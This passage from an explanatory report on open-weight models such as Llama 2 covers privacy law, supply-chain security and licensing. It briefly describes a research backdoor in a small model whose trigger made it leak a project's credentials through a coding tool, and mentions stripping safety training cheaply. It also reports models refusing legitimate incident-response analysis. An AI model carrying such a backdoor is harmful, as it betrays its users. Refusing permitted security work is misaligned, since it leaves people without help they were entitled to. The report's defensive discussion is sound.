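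Lopes's case falls between these. She is a private individual, but she once published the number herself. An authority would probably not make Meta use another 1.7 million chip-hours to retrain the 70B model for her. It might decide differently if she were hiding from a violent former partner.

When retraining is disproportionate, the CNIL recommends a filter, provided people cannot get around it. It prefers a general filter for personal details to a blacklist of people who have complained, because a blacklist can itself reveal who was in the training data. Either could work for a closed model. With Llama 2, a filter would protect Lopes only if the person running the model chose to install it, so it would hardly meet the CNIL's condition.

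Meta could instead edit the weights to replace the number with a placeholder, and publish the corrected version. The GDPR would then require it to tell everyone to whom it had disclosed the data, unless this was impossible or took disproportionate effort. The CNIL also wants developers to encourage people with old versions to delete or replace them. Meta has contact details for people who filled in its download form, but not for those who got the model from someone else.

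Lopes could also approach other companies that hold copies, if she could find them. In *AI* (2026), the CNIL describes a tool it built to trace models derived from a given open-weight model. The tool uses public information from Hugging Face, and a full search takes about 20 seconds. According to the CNIL's *Open source AI project*, a model derived from one that contains personal data is likely to contain it too. But the tool will miss copies that never appeared on Hugging Face, and the models it finds might not have kept the number.

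In practice, Lopes might get Meta to leave her number out of future training and perhaps to correct the version it distributes. Nobody could assure her that every copy was gone, so changing her number would probably protect her better.

### A hospital publishes a model trained on patient notes

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes Llama 2 on its patient notes and publishes the new weights. The hospital is responsible for using the notes and publishing the weights because it decided to do both. The CNIL (2024) says an organisation that fine-tunes a model has the same obligations as any other provider for the model it creates. Meta remains responsible for the text it used in pretraining, but it had no part in choosing the notes.

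The GDPR gives health data extra protection by prohibiting its processing unless a specific exception applies. The EDPB cites a ruling that one sensitive item can bring a whole mixed dataset under this prohibition. The hospital would need an exception for the fine-tuning and, if patient data remains in the weights, for publishing them as well. An exception that lets doctors keep notes to treat patients would be unlikely to cover publishing those notes.

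The Hamburg commissioner would also require a legal ground for the fine-tuning, and recommends using as little personal data as possible, and preferably synthetic examples instead. But under the commissioner's theory, the weights would not contain personal data even if the hospital published the model and strangers could extract patients' notes from it. The theory is least convincing here, since the commissioner acknowledges that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce their training data.

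The CNIL gives a similar example, in which a hospital fine-tunes a model to help write consultation reports. The training notes are pseudonymised, with names and other direct identifiers replaced. Simple prompts then get the model to output personal data from its pretraining text. The hospital can stop there and assume that attackers could extract patient data just as easily, or it can test stronger attacks to measure the risk to patients separately.

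A hospital that wants to publish its model needs those harder tests, which should include attacks that compare the model's weights with Meta's originals. Even good results would not guarantee that patients are safe from attacks people invent later.

The hospital would have more options if it kept the weights private. The CNIL accepts that a system built on a non-anonymous model can sometimes fall outside the GDPR if strong enough protections surround the model. One protection it lists is preventing users from accessing the model itself, which the hospital can no longer do once it publishes the weights.

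The hospital should also look into how Meta trained the original model. The EDPB expects organisations that deploy someone else's model to consider where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation. Meta's paper gives the hospital little information. The sources disclosed in *Kadrey v. Meta* help somewhat, but that case concerns copyright, so it does not establish whether Meta processed personal data lawfully.

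If someone extracts patient data from a published model, the hospital may have to report a data breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours, and warn patients if the risk to them is high. The CNIL notes that the hospital would not necessarily be at fault if it had tested the model properly and the attack was new and unforeseeable. The authority could make the hospital retrain the model or take it down, but other people would keep their copies. Because patients cannot change their medical history, the safest choice is not to publish the weights. If the hospital wants to share a model, it could train one on synthetic notes, after checking that they do not reproduce real ones.

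### Orders to delete a model

In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about face recognition and keeping photos after people closed their accounts. Deleting only the photos would have let Everalbum keep the benefit of having used them.

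An FTC order binds the company it names and those acting together with it, but not someone who independently downloaded Llama 2. To make that person delete their copy, the FTC would generally need a separate case showing that they had broken the law themselves. It would also have to find each downloader, and many would be outside the United States and beyond its practical reach.

European authorities can also order a developer to erase a model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says they should consider whether this is proportionate and whether a milder remedy, such as retraining, would be enough. Other companies in Europe that use a non-anonymous copy are each responsible for their own processing, so the authorities can act against them too, but only one at a time.

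Regulators could also ask large hosting sites to remove a model. This would make it harder to find, but the torrent of the first Llama stayed available after Meta sent takedown notices.

Deleting a model that exists only on its developer's servers takes away the developer's benefit and stops the model from revealing anyone's data. Deleting Meta's copy of Llama 2 would prevent Meta from distributing the model or building on it, but would do little to protect people whose details the model had memorised, because others have copies.

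### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that the GDPR would no longer cover pseudonymised data, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The Council decided to keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position.

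The Council did accept a new article stating that companies may rely on legitimate interest, instead of consent, when they process personal data to develop or operate an AI model. Developers often rely on this ground already, but its legality has been disputed, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Rudl says people would keep their right to object, but the privacy group noyb says in *AI* (2026) that the change creates "massive loopholes for AI".

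The new article would make it harder to argue that a developer had no legal ground for training on personal data, and so harder to justify an order to delete the model. Unless the definition of personal data changes, authorities will still have to decide for each model whether its weights contain any.

None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October 2026, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

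## Running a downloaded model: private prompts and new security duties

People paste contracts, medical notes and unpublished code into language models. A customer of a closed service sends all of this text to the company that runs the model, while someone who runs Llama 2 on their own computer does not have to send it to anyone. But whoever runs the model locally also takes on security work that the company would otherwise do.

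Hugging Face benefited from this in July 2026, when its staff investigated an attack on the company. According to AvePoint's *Are Open-Weight AI Models a Cybersecurity Threat?*, they wanted a model to help analyse some 17,000 recorded events, but the first models they tried refused to process the attackers' code and commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and ran it locally. It did the work, and the credentials in the records never left Hugging Face's systems.

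### Whether the model fits on the machine

The main practical limit is memory. A model with $N$ weights, stored at $b$ bits each, takes up

$$\frac{N \times b}{8} \text{ bytes}$$

Meta released Llama 2 at 16 bits per weight. Quantisation makes the file smaller by rounding each weight to fewer bits. Four bits can represent only $2^4 = 16$ values, so the software usually splits the weights into small groups, stores a scale for each group, and rounds each weight to one of 16 steps on its group's scale.

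| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | A machine that could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | An ordinary laptop with 8 GB of memory |
| 13B | 26 GB | 6.5 GB | A laptop with 16 GB |
| 70B | 140 GB | 35 GB | A high-end laptop or desktop with 64 GB |

Actual 4-bit files are somewhat larger because they also store scaling factors, and a long conversation takes another gigabyte or two of memory. At 16 bits, the 70B model needs at least two data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each.

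A model that fits in memory may still be slow, because the computer has to read nearly every weight to produce each token. Suppose a solicitor wants a 400-word summary of a client's file and has a laptop with 64 GB of memory, which it can read at 100 GB a second. The 4-bit 70B model takes up about 35 GB, so the laptop can produce at most about 3 tokens, or roughly 2 words, a second. The summary would take over three minutes, plus the time to process the file. The 7B model could write one in about 20 seconds, though probably not as well. Either model is feasible for one person, but a firm with fifty solicitors would need a server.

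Most people who run models themselves seem to make the same compromise. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* surveyed computers running Ollama, a popular program for running models, that anyone could reach over the internet. Of the quantisation formats the researchers saw, 72% used 4 bits and 19% used 16 bits. Models most commonly had 8 to 14 billion parameters.

The solicitor can check that the model runs locally by disconnecting the laptop from the internet and asking it a question. This test does not show whether the program sends data once the connection returns. The program may keep logs or report usage to its maker, and a model with a web search tool will put parts of the client's file into its queries unless someone prevents it.

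### When another company hosts the model

Many people use open-weight models without ever downloading them. They send prompts to a company that runs the model, much as they would with a closed model. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), advice to businesses from the law firm Cooley, counts the freedom to run a model entirely on one's own systems as a main advantage of open weights. It also notes that using a provider's service means sending the provider prompts and data.

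| Arrangement | Who can get at the prompts | Who secures the server |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 on the user's own machine | The user | The user |
| Llama 2 on a rented server that the user manages | The user, and possibly the cloud company | Both |
| Llama 2 as a service from a hosting company | The hosting company | The hosting company |
| A closed model | The developer or its hosting partner | The developer or its hosting partner |

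If the solicitor uses a hosted Llama 2, the privacy of the client's file depends on the contract, how long the host keeps its logs and how well it protects them. The open weights do not make the file any more private. The solicitor also has to trust the host to say truthfully which model is running.

Open weights still let the solicitor choose a host. Several companies can offer the same model, so the solicitor can pick one in the right country or with better terms, and later move the work to a local machine without changing models. Meta does not see the prompts unless it is the host. On a rented server, a trusted execution environment (the sealed-off part of a chip described earlier) can also keep the cloud company from reading the prompts while the model runs, though the solicitor has to trust the chip's maker.

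A host may check models before offering them. Microsoft scans widely used models in its Azure AI Foundry catalogue for malware and signs of tampering, but it says that no scan can detect every malicious action and that customers must decide which model providers to trust, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*.

### Hashes and signatures

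Someone who downloads Llama 2 from anywhere but Meta needs to know whether the copy is genuine. A common check is to compute the download's hash, the short fingerprint described earlier, and compare it with the one the developer published. The hash function SHA-256 gives 64 characters for a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

This works only if the published hash is genuine too. An attacker who takes over a download page can replace both the file and the hash beside it, and the two will match. A digital signature deals with this problem. The developer uses a secret key to compute a signature $s$ from the file's hash $H$, and anyone can check it with the matching public key:

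$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{secret}}, H), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, H, s) = \text{true}$$

An attacker who alters the file cannot make a valid signature for the new hash without the secret key. Users still have to be sure that the public key is Meta's and that nobody has stolen the secret key.

Quantisation complicates both checks. It changes almost every byte, so a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 cannot match the hash of Meta's 16-bit file. The user can confirm only that the copy is the one a third party converted and published. A careful user can instead download the 16-bit weights, check them and quantise them locally, which takes very little computing compared with training.

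In October 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance for companies that use open-weight models. Scovetta (2026) announced it on Microsoft's security blog in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that the guidance tells companies to "establish provenance before behavior". This means they should find out where a file came from before they test what the model does, because tests can't establish that the file is the original. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk.

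One of Markovic's examples supports that order. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model, using a public dataset and a rented chip. When the researchers ran the model in OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, the trigger made it leak a project's credentials. A company that tested this copy without the trigger would probably find nothing wrong, but comparing hashes would immediately show that the copy differed from the original.

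A valid signature would not help if poisoned training text had already put a backdoor in the original developer's model. In February 2026, Microsoft published research towards a scanner to find backdoored open-weight models at scale, but as earlier sections explained, no scan can rule backdoors out.

### Model names that change hands

Software often downloads a model from Hugging Face by name, in the form author/model. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that this is unsafe because Hugging Face let anyone register the author name of a deleted account. An attacker could then upload a malicious model under the old author/model name, and any program that still used that name would download the attacker's version.

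Programs that request a deleted model normally get an error, so someone may notice. The danger is harder to spot when a company has transferred its models to a new account and then deleted the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so everything appears to work. If an attacker registers the old name, the redirection stops and users get the attacker's model without interruption.

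Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on two large cloud platforms. They found models that Google's Vertex AI still listed as verified although the authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the account names and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection back to their computers. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained control of the isolated environment where it ran. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects.

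They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now looks for abandoned models every day and blocks their deployment. That protects Google's customers, but not someone whose own script downloads a model by name.

OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports experts' advice to pin each model to a specific commit and keep a copy in a trusted place. A commit is a saved version of a repository, and its identifier is computed from its contents. If an attacker recreates the repository with different files, a program that requests the old commit will get an error instead of the malicious model. An organisation that has stored its own copy can keep using it.

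### Model files that run code

Weights are numbers, but some of the file formats that store them can also carry instructions. Python's pickle format stores the steps for rebuilding an object, which can include calls to other functions, and loading the file runs those steps. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file with an added command to delete everything on the computer. The command runs as the file loads, even if the victim never gives the model a prompt.

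The safetensors format prevents this because its files contain no code to run. A file begins with a list of the model's tensors (arrays of numbers), giving each one's name, dimensions and position in the file. The numbers follow, and the loading program copies them into memory.

*PickleBall* (2025) tracked Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. It found that pickle models were still common as of March 2025 and that their monthly downloads were rising, even though safetensors is safer. Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version beside it for older software, so users may load the risky file without noticing. Users can avoid this by setting their software to accept only safetensors.

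A safe weight format does not protect someone who runs a malicious script that comes with the model. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal details in text so that people can remove them (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy among the most popular repositories on Hugging Face (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026).

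The attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, but added an instruction to run a file called start.bat or loader.py. The script displayed fake training output, then downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other files from Windows computers. The attack failed silently on Macs and Linux machines.

The fake repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes the attackers almost certainly inflated both numbers, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns, so popularity is weak evidence that a model is safe. A file downloaded from the fake repository would also have matched the hash shown there, so users needed to start from OpenAI's own page. Nobody knows how many people ran the script. HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical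 script in six repositories under another account, some with names that suggested well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

### Servers left open to the internet

People who run a model for several users usually put it on a server that accepts requests over a network. If they set it up badly, strangers can use it too. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 publicly reachable computers running Ollama in 130 countries. Llama was the most common model family on them.

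Many of the machines were online only briefly, and 36% appeared in the scans just once. The more serious risk comes from about 23,000 that stayed reachable and accounted for most of the activity. The researchers also could not identify the network type of 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on how they classified them, so it would be hard to find and warn the owners.

A stranger who finds an open server can use it to write spam while its owner pays for the electricity. The privacy risk is greater if the model can search an organisation's files, because the stranger could ask for any passwords or keys in them, and a model with no access controls may answer. More than 48% of the servers advertised tool calling, which lets a model request actions from other software, such as reading a file or running a program. SentinelLABS does not report how many of the servers held confidential documents.

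Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes a more direct way to get at private prompts. It concerns a flaw in Ollama, disclosed on 5 May 2026, that an attacker could exploit in three steps without a password:

1. The attacker uploads a model file in GGUF, a format for weights that Ollama uses. The file gives a much larger size for one of its tensors than the data it actually contains.
2. The attacker tells Ollama to build a model from the file. Ollama trusts the stated size, reads past the end of the data and copies whatever is next in memory into the new model. This can include other users' prompts and the keys to other services.
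3. The attacker uses Ollama's own publishing function to send the new model, with the stolen data inside, to another server.

A malicious file can exploit a bug in the program that reads it, even if the file contains no code. Data-only formats prevent one kind of attack, but users still depend on the loading software to check the file.

Cyera put the number of exposed Ollama servers at about 300,000. That does not show growth since the SentinelLABS survey, because the two companies may have counted differently. SentinelLABS says that by default Ollama accepts connections only from the same computer, while Cyera says that by default it listens on every network connection. They may be describing different ways of installing it. Both companies sell security products and have an interest in drawing attention to such risks, but anyone who runs Ollama can check the setting on their own machine.

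The solicitor working alone should set the program to accept connections only from the laptop it runs on. A firm that shares one server needs a firewall and a login for every user. If a vulnerable server was open to the internet, Cyera also advises replacing the passwords and keys it held.

### Filters, logs and fixes

Someone who puts a chatbot based on Llama 2 on a website has to arrange the filtering, monitoring and repairs that a closed model's developer would usually handle.

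Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023), for developers building on Llama 2, describes two ways to filter answers. A blocklist stops the chatbot from using certain words or phrases. It is easy to set up but can block a medical answer because of a word that is offensive in other contexts. A classifier, which is a model trained to classify text by its meaning, is harder to build but can catch wording that is not on a list. Meta advises developers to test filters in every language their users speak, since Llama 2 was trained mostly on English text.

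Online content filters can undo the privacy gained by running a model locally. Meta's recommended tools include Microsoft's content-filtering service on Azure. A clinic that runs Llama 2 on its own server but sends each prompt to an online filter is giving patients' information to another company. To avoid this, it would need a filter that runs locally, which takes more memory and someone to maintain it.

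Monitoring a model can also reduce privacy. Meta advises developers to review users' reports and samples of the model's answers, which requires keeping some conversations. An organisation that runs a model locally to protect its documents should decide how long to keep these records and who may read them.

Whoever runs the model also has to keep track of fixes to the weights and the software around them. Meta tells developers to use the latest version of its models but cannot send it to them automatically. Software fixes are easier to install, but users may not learn that they need them. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) notes that Ollama's developers fixed the Bleeding Llama flaw on 25 February 2026, ten weeks before Cyera made it public. People who installed updates promptly were protected from it before they had heard of it. But Ollama's automatic updater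 for Windows had unfixed flaws of its own, so NewMaxx recommended turning it off and updating by hand.

### Two guides, three years apart

Meta's guide and the Microsoft and Nvidia guidance both leave much of the work to the organisation that uses the model. Meta assumes that a developer already has a genuine copy of Llama 2 and wants to build a product that behaves well, whereas Microsoft and Nvidia start with the possibility that someone has altered the file. The four stages in Meta's guide are choosing a use, fine-tuning the model, filtering prompts and answers, and giving users information and ways to report problems.

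| Duty | Meta, 2023 | Microsoft and Nvidia, 2026, as Markovic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Meta trained the chat models; developers who start from a base model should do their own | The original safeguards may be missing or weakened by the time a company gets the model |
| Judging the risks of a particular use | The product's developer | The company using the model |
| Confirming that the file is genuine | Not one of the four stages | The company using the model, before it tests behaviour |
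| Filters and monitoring | The product's developer | The company using the model, where a closed model's provider might have supplied them |
| Testing for leaks of personal data | The product's developer, especially after fine-tuning on personal data | Data protection is one of five categories of risk |

The later guidance fits the incidents of 2025 and 2026 better, because Meta's advice on filters would not have protected anyone from the fake Privacy Filter or a hijacked model name. Markovic also reports a warning from Microsoft and Nvidia that compressing or merging models can weaken their safeguards without making them worse at their tasks. So a company that downloads a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 should repeat the safety tests on that copy rather than rely on Meta's results for the original.

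Microsoft sells hosted models and security tools, so it has a commercial reason to stress the burdens of running a model oneself. But its guidance says the risk depends on the model, how it is used and the safeguards around it, and does not treat open weights as dangerous in themselves.

Companies that run their own models may also have less legal protection. Many hosted services come with an indemnity, a promise to cover certain legal costs, for example if the model's output infringes someone's copyright. Cooley warns that a company running an open-weight model itself may have no such promise. It recommends having people review the output and deciding in advance who will bear the liability.

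A hospital with its own security staff can reasonably take on these duties to keep patients' notes in-house. A small business that wants a public chatbot may be safer paying a careful host, if it can accept the host seeing its customers' messages. The solicitor with a laptop has the easiest task. The model serves one person, accepts no outside connections and has no access to other software, so there is little to secure beyond the laptop, the downloaded files and the program that runs them.

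## What the Llama 2 licence allows, forbids and can enforce

Once someone has downloaded Llama 2, the licence is Meta's only way to limit what they do with it. The terms are generous to most users, but they exclude Meta's largest competitors and forbid a long list of uses.

### Permission, risk and termination

Licensees may use, copy, modify and redistribute Llama 2 anywhere in the world without paying Meta. They own the changes they make, so a firm that fine-tunes the model on its own records can keep the result private or sell it.

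In return, users take on most of the legal risk. Meta supplies the models "as is" and does not promise that they respect other people's copyrights, which matters because they were trained partly on Books3. The agreement also limits Meta's liability to users, with no similar limit on what users may owe Meta. Users must indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use or distribution of the models. If a start-up's Llama 2 chatbot falsely told people that a dentist had injured a patient, and the dentist sued both the start-up and Meta, the start-up would have to cover Meta's costs as well as its own.

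Users lose the licence on the day they sue Meta or anyone else claiming that Llama 2 or its output infringes their intellectual property. A novelist who runs Llama 2 at home would lose the right to use it by joining a case like *Kadrey v. Meta*.

Meta can also end the agreement, but only if a user breaks one of its terms. It does not have to give a warning or time to fix the breach. Once the agreement ends, the user must stop using the models and delete them.

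### Companies with more than 700 million users

A company needs separate permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly active users when Meta released Llama 2. Meta can refuse for any reason, and until it agrees, the company may not use the models at all, even for research. The count includes users of affiliated companies' products, and it applies whether or not the products involve AI. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives customers of software and hardware as examples of users.

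Fortune (2023) described the clause as a move to lock out rivals. Meta counts users only in the calendar month before a model's release, which for Llama 2 was June 2023. Suppose a messaging service had 400 million users that month and passed 700 million in July 2024. It can go on using Llama 2 without asking Meta, even in products for all its new users. It can also use Llama 3.1, which came out in July 2024, because Meta counts users in June. But it needs permission for Llama 3.2, because Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) gives a release date of 25 September, so Meta counts users in August.

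The licence is harder to apply to takeovers. Suppose a company with a billion users buys a small start-up that builds on Llama 2. The start-up was independent in June 2023, so it can argue that it met the condition and keeps its licence. The buyer did not meet the condition, and the start-up cannot pass on its licence, which is non-transferable. It is also unclear whether "affiliates" means companies that were affiliated in 2023 or those affiliated now, so the buyer would be wise to ask Meta.

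The buyer's staff could still use another company's writing assistant with Llama 2 inside it, because the user limit does not apply to people who receive the model as part of a finished product.

### The ban on improving other models

Llama 2 licensees may not use the models or their output to improve any other large language model. A student who has Llama 2 write 10,000 sample answers and then fine-tunes a Mistral model on them breaks the licence.

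The wording leaves gaps. The licence would seem to let the student train a small spam filter on the same answers, since a spam filter is not a large language model. Meta's FAQ describes the ban as covering any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise", but a court would start from the contract, which is narrower. If the student instead posted the answers online and another laboratory collected them as training text, that laboratory might never have agreed to any terms with Meta.

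### The acceptable use policy

The policy forbids four broad kinds of conduct: breaking the law or violating other people's rights, engaging in activities that risk death or injury, deceiving people, and failing to tell end users about a system's known dangers. Users also promise not to let others use Llama 2 in these ways, so a business with a public chatbot has to keep some watch on how its customers use it.

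The privacy clause forbids collecting, disclosing, generating or inferring sensitive or private information about people "without rights and consents required by applicable laws". This can cover both extracting Maria Lopes's phone number and guessing her age from her posts. But the clause applies only where the law already requires those rights or consents, so it gives her little extra protection in a country with weak privacy law.

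The malware clause has no such qualification. It bans creating malicious code or doing anything else that could interfere with a computer system. Read literally, it forbids a security tester from having Llama 2 write a harmless virus to check a consenting client's defences. Meta might well have no objection, and in its FAQ it invites people to ask for permission if the policy forbids their plans.

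The same FAQ explains the ban on operating critical infrastructure. An electric company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid, but it may use Llama for unrelated work, such as answering job applicants.

The licence expressly allows modification, and its list of forbidden uses does not include removing the model's refusals. Someone who spends $200 undoing Meta's safety training therefore does not break the licence by doing so, but they do break it if they use the altered model for something on the list.

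Meta also refers readers to the "most recent copy" of the policy on its website. Someone who accepted the licence in 2023 could reasonably dispute whether a ban Meta added later applies to them.

### How later licences changed

Meta kept the basic structure for later Llama models but changed several terms. The table adds Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026.

| Term | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 4 | Muse Glimmer |
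|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra permission above 700 million users | Yes, counted in June 2023 | Yes, counted in June 2024 | Yes, counted in March 2025 | No |
| Improving other models with the output | Forbidden for language models | Allowed, with a naming rule | Allowed, with a naming rule | Allowed |
| "Built with Llama" notice | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Acceptable use policy in the licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
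| Limits on EU users | No | No | Yes, for multimodal models | No |

Under the naming rule, anyone who uses a Llama model's output to train another model and then distributes the new model must begin its name with "Llama". Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) also requires anyone who distributes a product containing the model to display a prominent "Built with Llama" notice. According to the FAQ, a footnote in a four-page article would not be prominent enough.

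Meta has since moved further from the Llama 2 ban. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg tried to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation (training one model on another's output, as the student did).

The European limits apply to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta withheld the licence for these models in Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 from people who live in the EU and companies based there. The limits cover both models released in the main Llama 4 family, Scout and Maverick. An engineer who lives in Lyon and works directly for a Canadian company may use Llama 4 at work but not for a hobby project at home. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* makes an exception for end users of products that contain the models, so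 the Canadian company may sell a product based on Llama 4 in France, even though a French competitor may not build one.

Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists the model's licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that predates modern language models. It lets anyone use, change and sell the material for any purpose. People who redistribute it must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed. Gemma 4 from Google, Qwen 3 from Alibaba and gpt-oss from OpenAI also use Apache 2.0, but Meta's Muse Spark Open has a custom licence.

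### Why the Open Source Initiative objects

Meta called Llama 2 open source from its release. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of the term for software, asked Meta to stop. Under that definition, a licence may not discriminate against people or groups, or against fields of work. The OSI argues in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* that the 700 million limit breaks the first rule and the acceptable use policy breaks the second.

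OSI opposes use restrictions because, it argues, nobody can foresee what a technology will be good for. The core of the Linux operating system ended up in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets because its licence did not rule them out. Meta's bans on uses involving critical infrastructure and controlled substances could block useful work, such as research on painkillers. OSI objects even to the requirement to obey the law, since laws differ between countries and some are unjust. For example, a dissident who used Llama 2 to draft a leaflet that broke censorship laws would also breach Meta's licence.

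Meta's most direct reply is in its FAQ, under the question of whether Llama models are open source. Meta says they come under a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protection against misuse. This does not answer yes or no, and it comes close to conceding OSI's point. Preventing misuse is a fair defence of the ban on making weapons, but it does not explain the 700 million limit, which depends on a company's size rather than what it does with the model.

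The Open Source Initiative (OSI) repeated its complaint about Llama 3 in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. The article overstated the European limits by saying that Meta excluded everyone in the EU from using the model, when the text-only versions remained available. OSI is right on the main question, because the Llama licences fail a definition that existed long before them.

A permissive licence may no longer be enough to make a model open source. In late 2024, OSI issued a separate definition for open-source AI, and the Linux Foundation published its own. Both require information about the training data, according to Fortune (2024), and Meta had disclosed very little about Llama 2's. The term is still used more loosely than these definitions allow. For example, Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls that model open source because of its Apache licence.

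### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and waives some of them for open-source releases. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission (2025) explains that providers of these releases do not have to document the model's training and testing for regulators, prepare documentation for companies that build on the model or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need a policy for complying with copyright law and a summary of the training content, because publishing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about either.

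The size of a model matters too. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model is $10^{23}$ training operations. A common estimate is six operations for each weight and each token of training text, which for Llama 2 70B gives

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{23}$$

The 13B model also passes the threshold, at about $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, while the 7B model falls just short. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act, as passed in 2024, presumes for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, about twelve times the amount Llama 2 70B needed.

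Llama 2's licence almost certainly fails the Commission's conditions. It requires additional licensing above a certain number of monthly users, which the Commission gives as an example of a disqualifying term. The ban on using Llama 2 to improve other language models is probably also a problem, since the Commission accepts few restrictions on use beyond attribution and sharing under similar terms. For the later multimodal models, the European limits conflict with the condition that anyone interested can get the model.

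Even Meta's download form could count against it, because the Commission treats collecting personal data in exchange for access like charging money, unless the provider uses the data strictly for security. People who fill in the form for Llama 2 agree that Meta may process and share their contact details under its general privacy policy.

The Commission is more lenient than OSI about forbidden uses. It accepts safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and based on objective criteria. Meta could therefore probably keep a ban on weapons development and still qualify if it dropped the user limit and the other commercial restrictions. Muse Glimmer's licence already meets the conditions.

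The European Commission explains in its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* that the guidelines do not bind the courts, but that it will follow them in enforcing the Act. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR. According to Mayer Brown, the open-source exemption is still in place.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding documents and access to models, ordering corrective measures, and fining a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

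All the Llama models were on the market before 2 August 2025, so Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply. By then it should produce a summary of the training content for the Llama 2 models that count as general-purpose, whether or not it qualifies for the exemption. Outsiders could learn more about the sources from this summary than from Meta's paper, but they could not use it to search for a particular book or phone number.

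A company that fine-tunes Llama 2 usually takes on none of these duties. It becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly, and then it has to document only its own changes.

### ChatBIT and Meta's response

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military use that they had built on a Llama model. Two of their three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. Reuters reported on the paper that November, and Dawn republished the article as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024).

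The researchers had fine-tuned the model to answer military questions and help gather and process intelligence. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions. They wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or whether anyone had put it into service. Cheung (2024) judged in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* that ChatBIT appeared successful in demonstrations. Reuters could not confirm its abilities.

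Meta's policy forbids military uses and espionage. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A spokesperson added that the alleged role of one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI.

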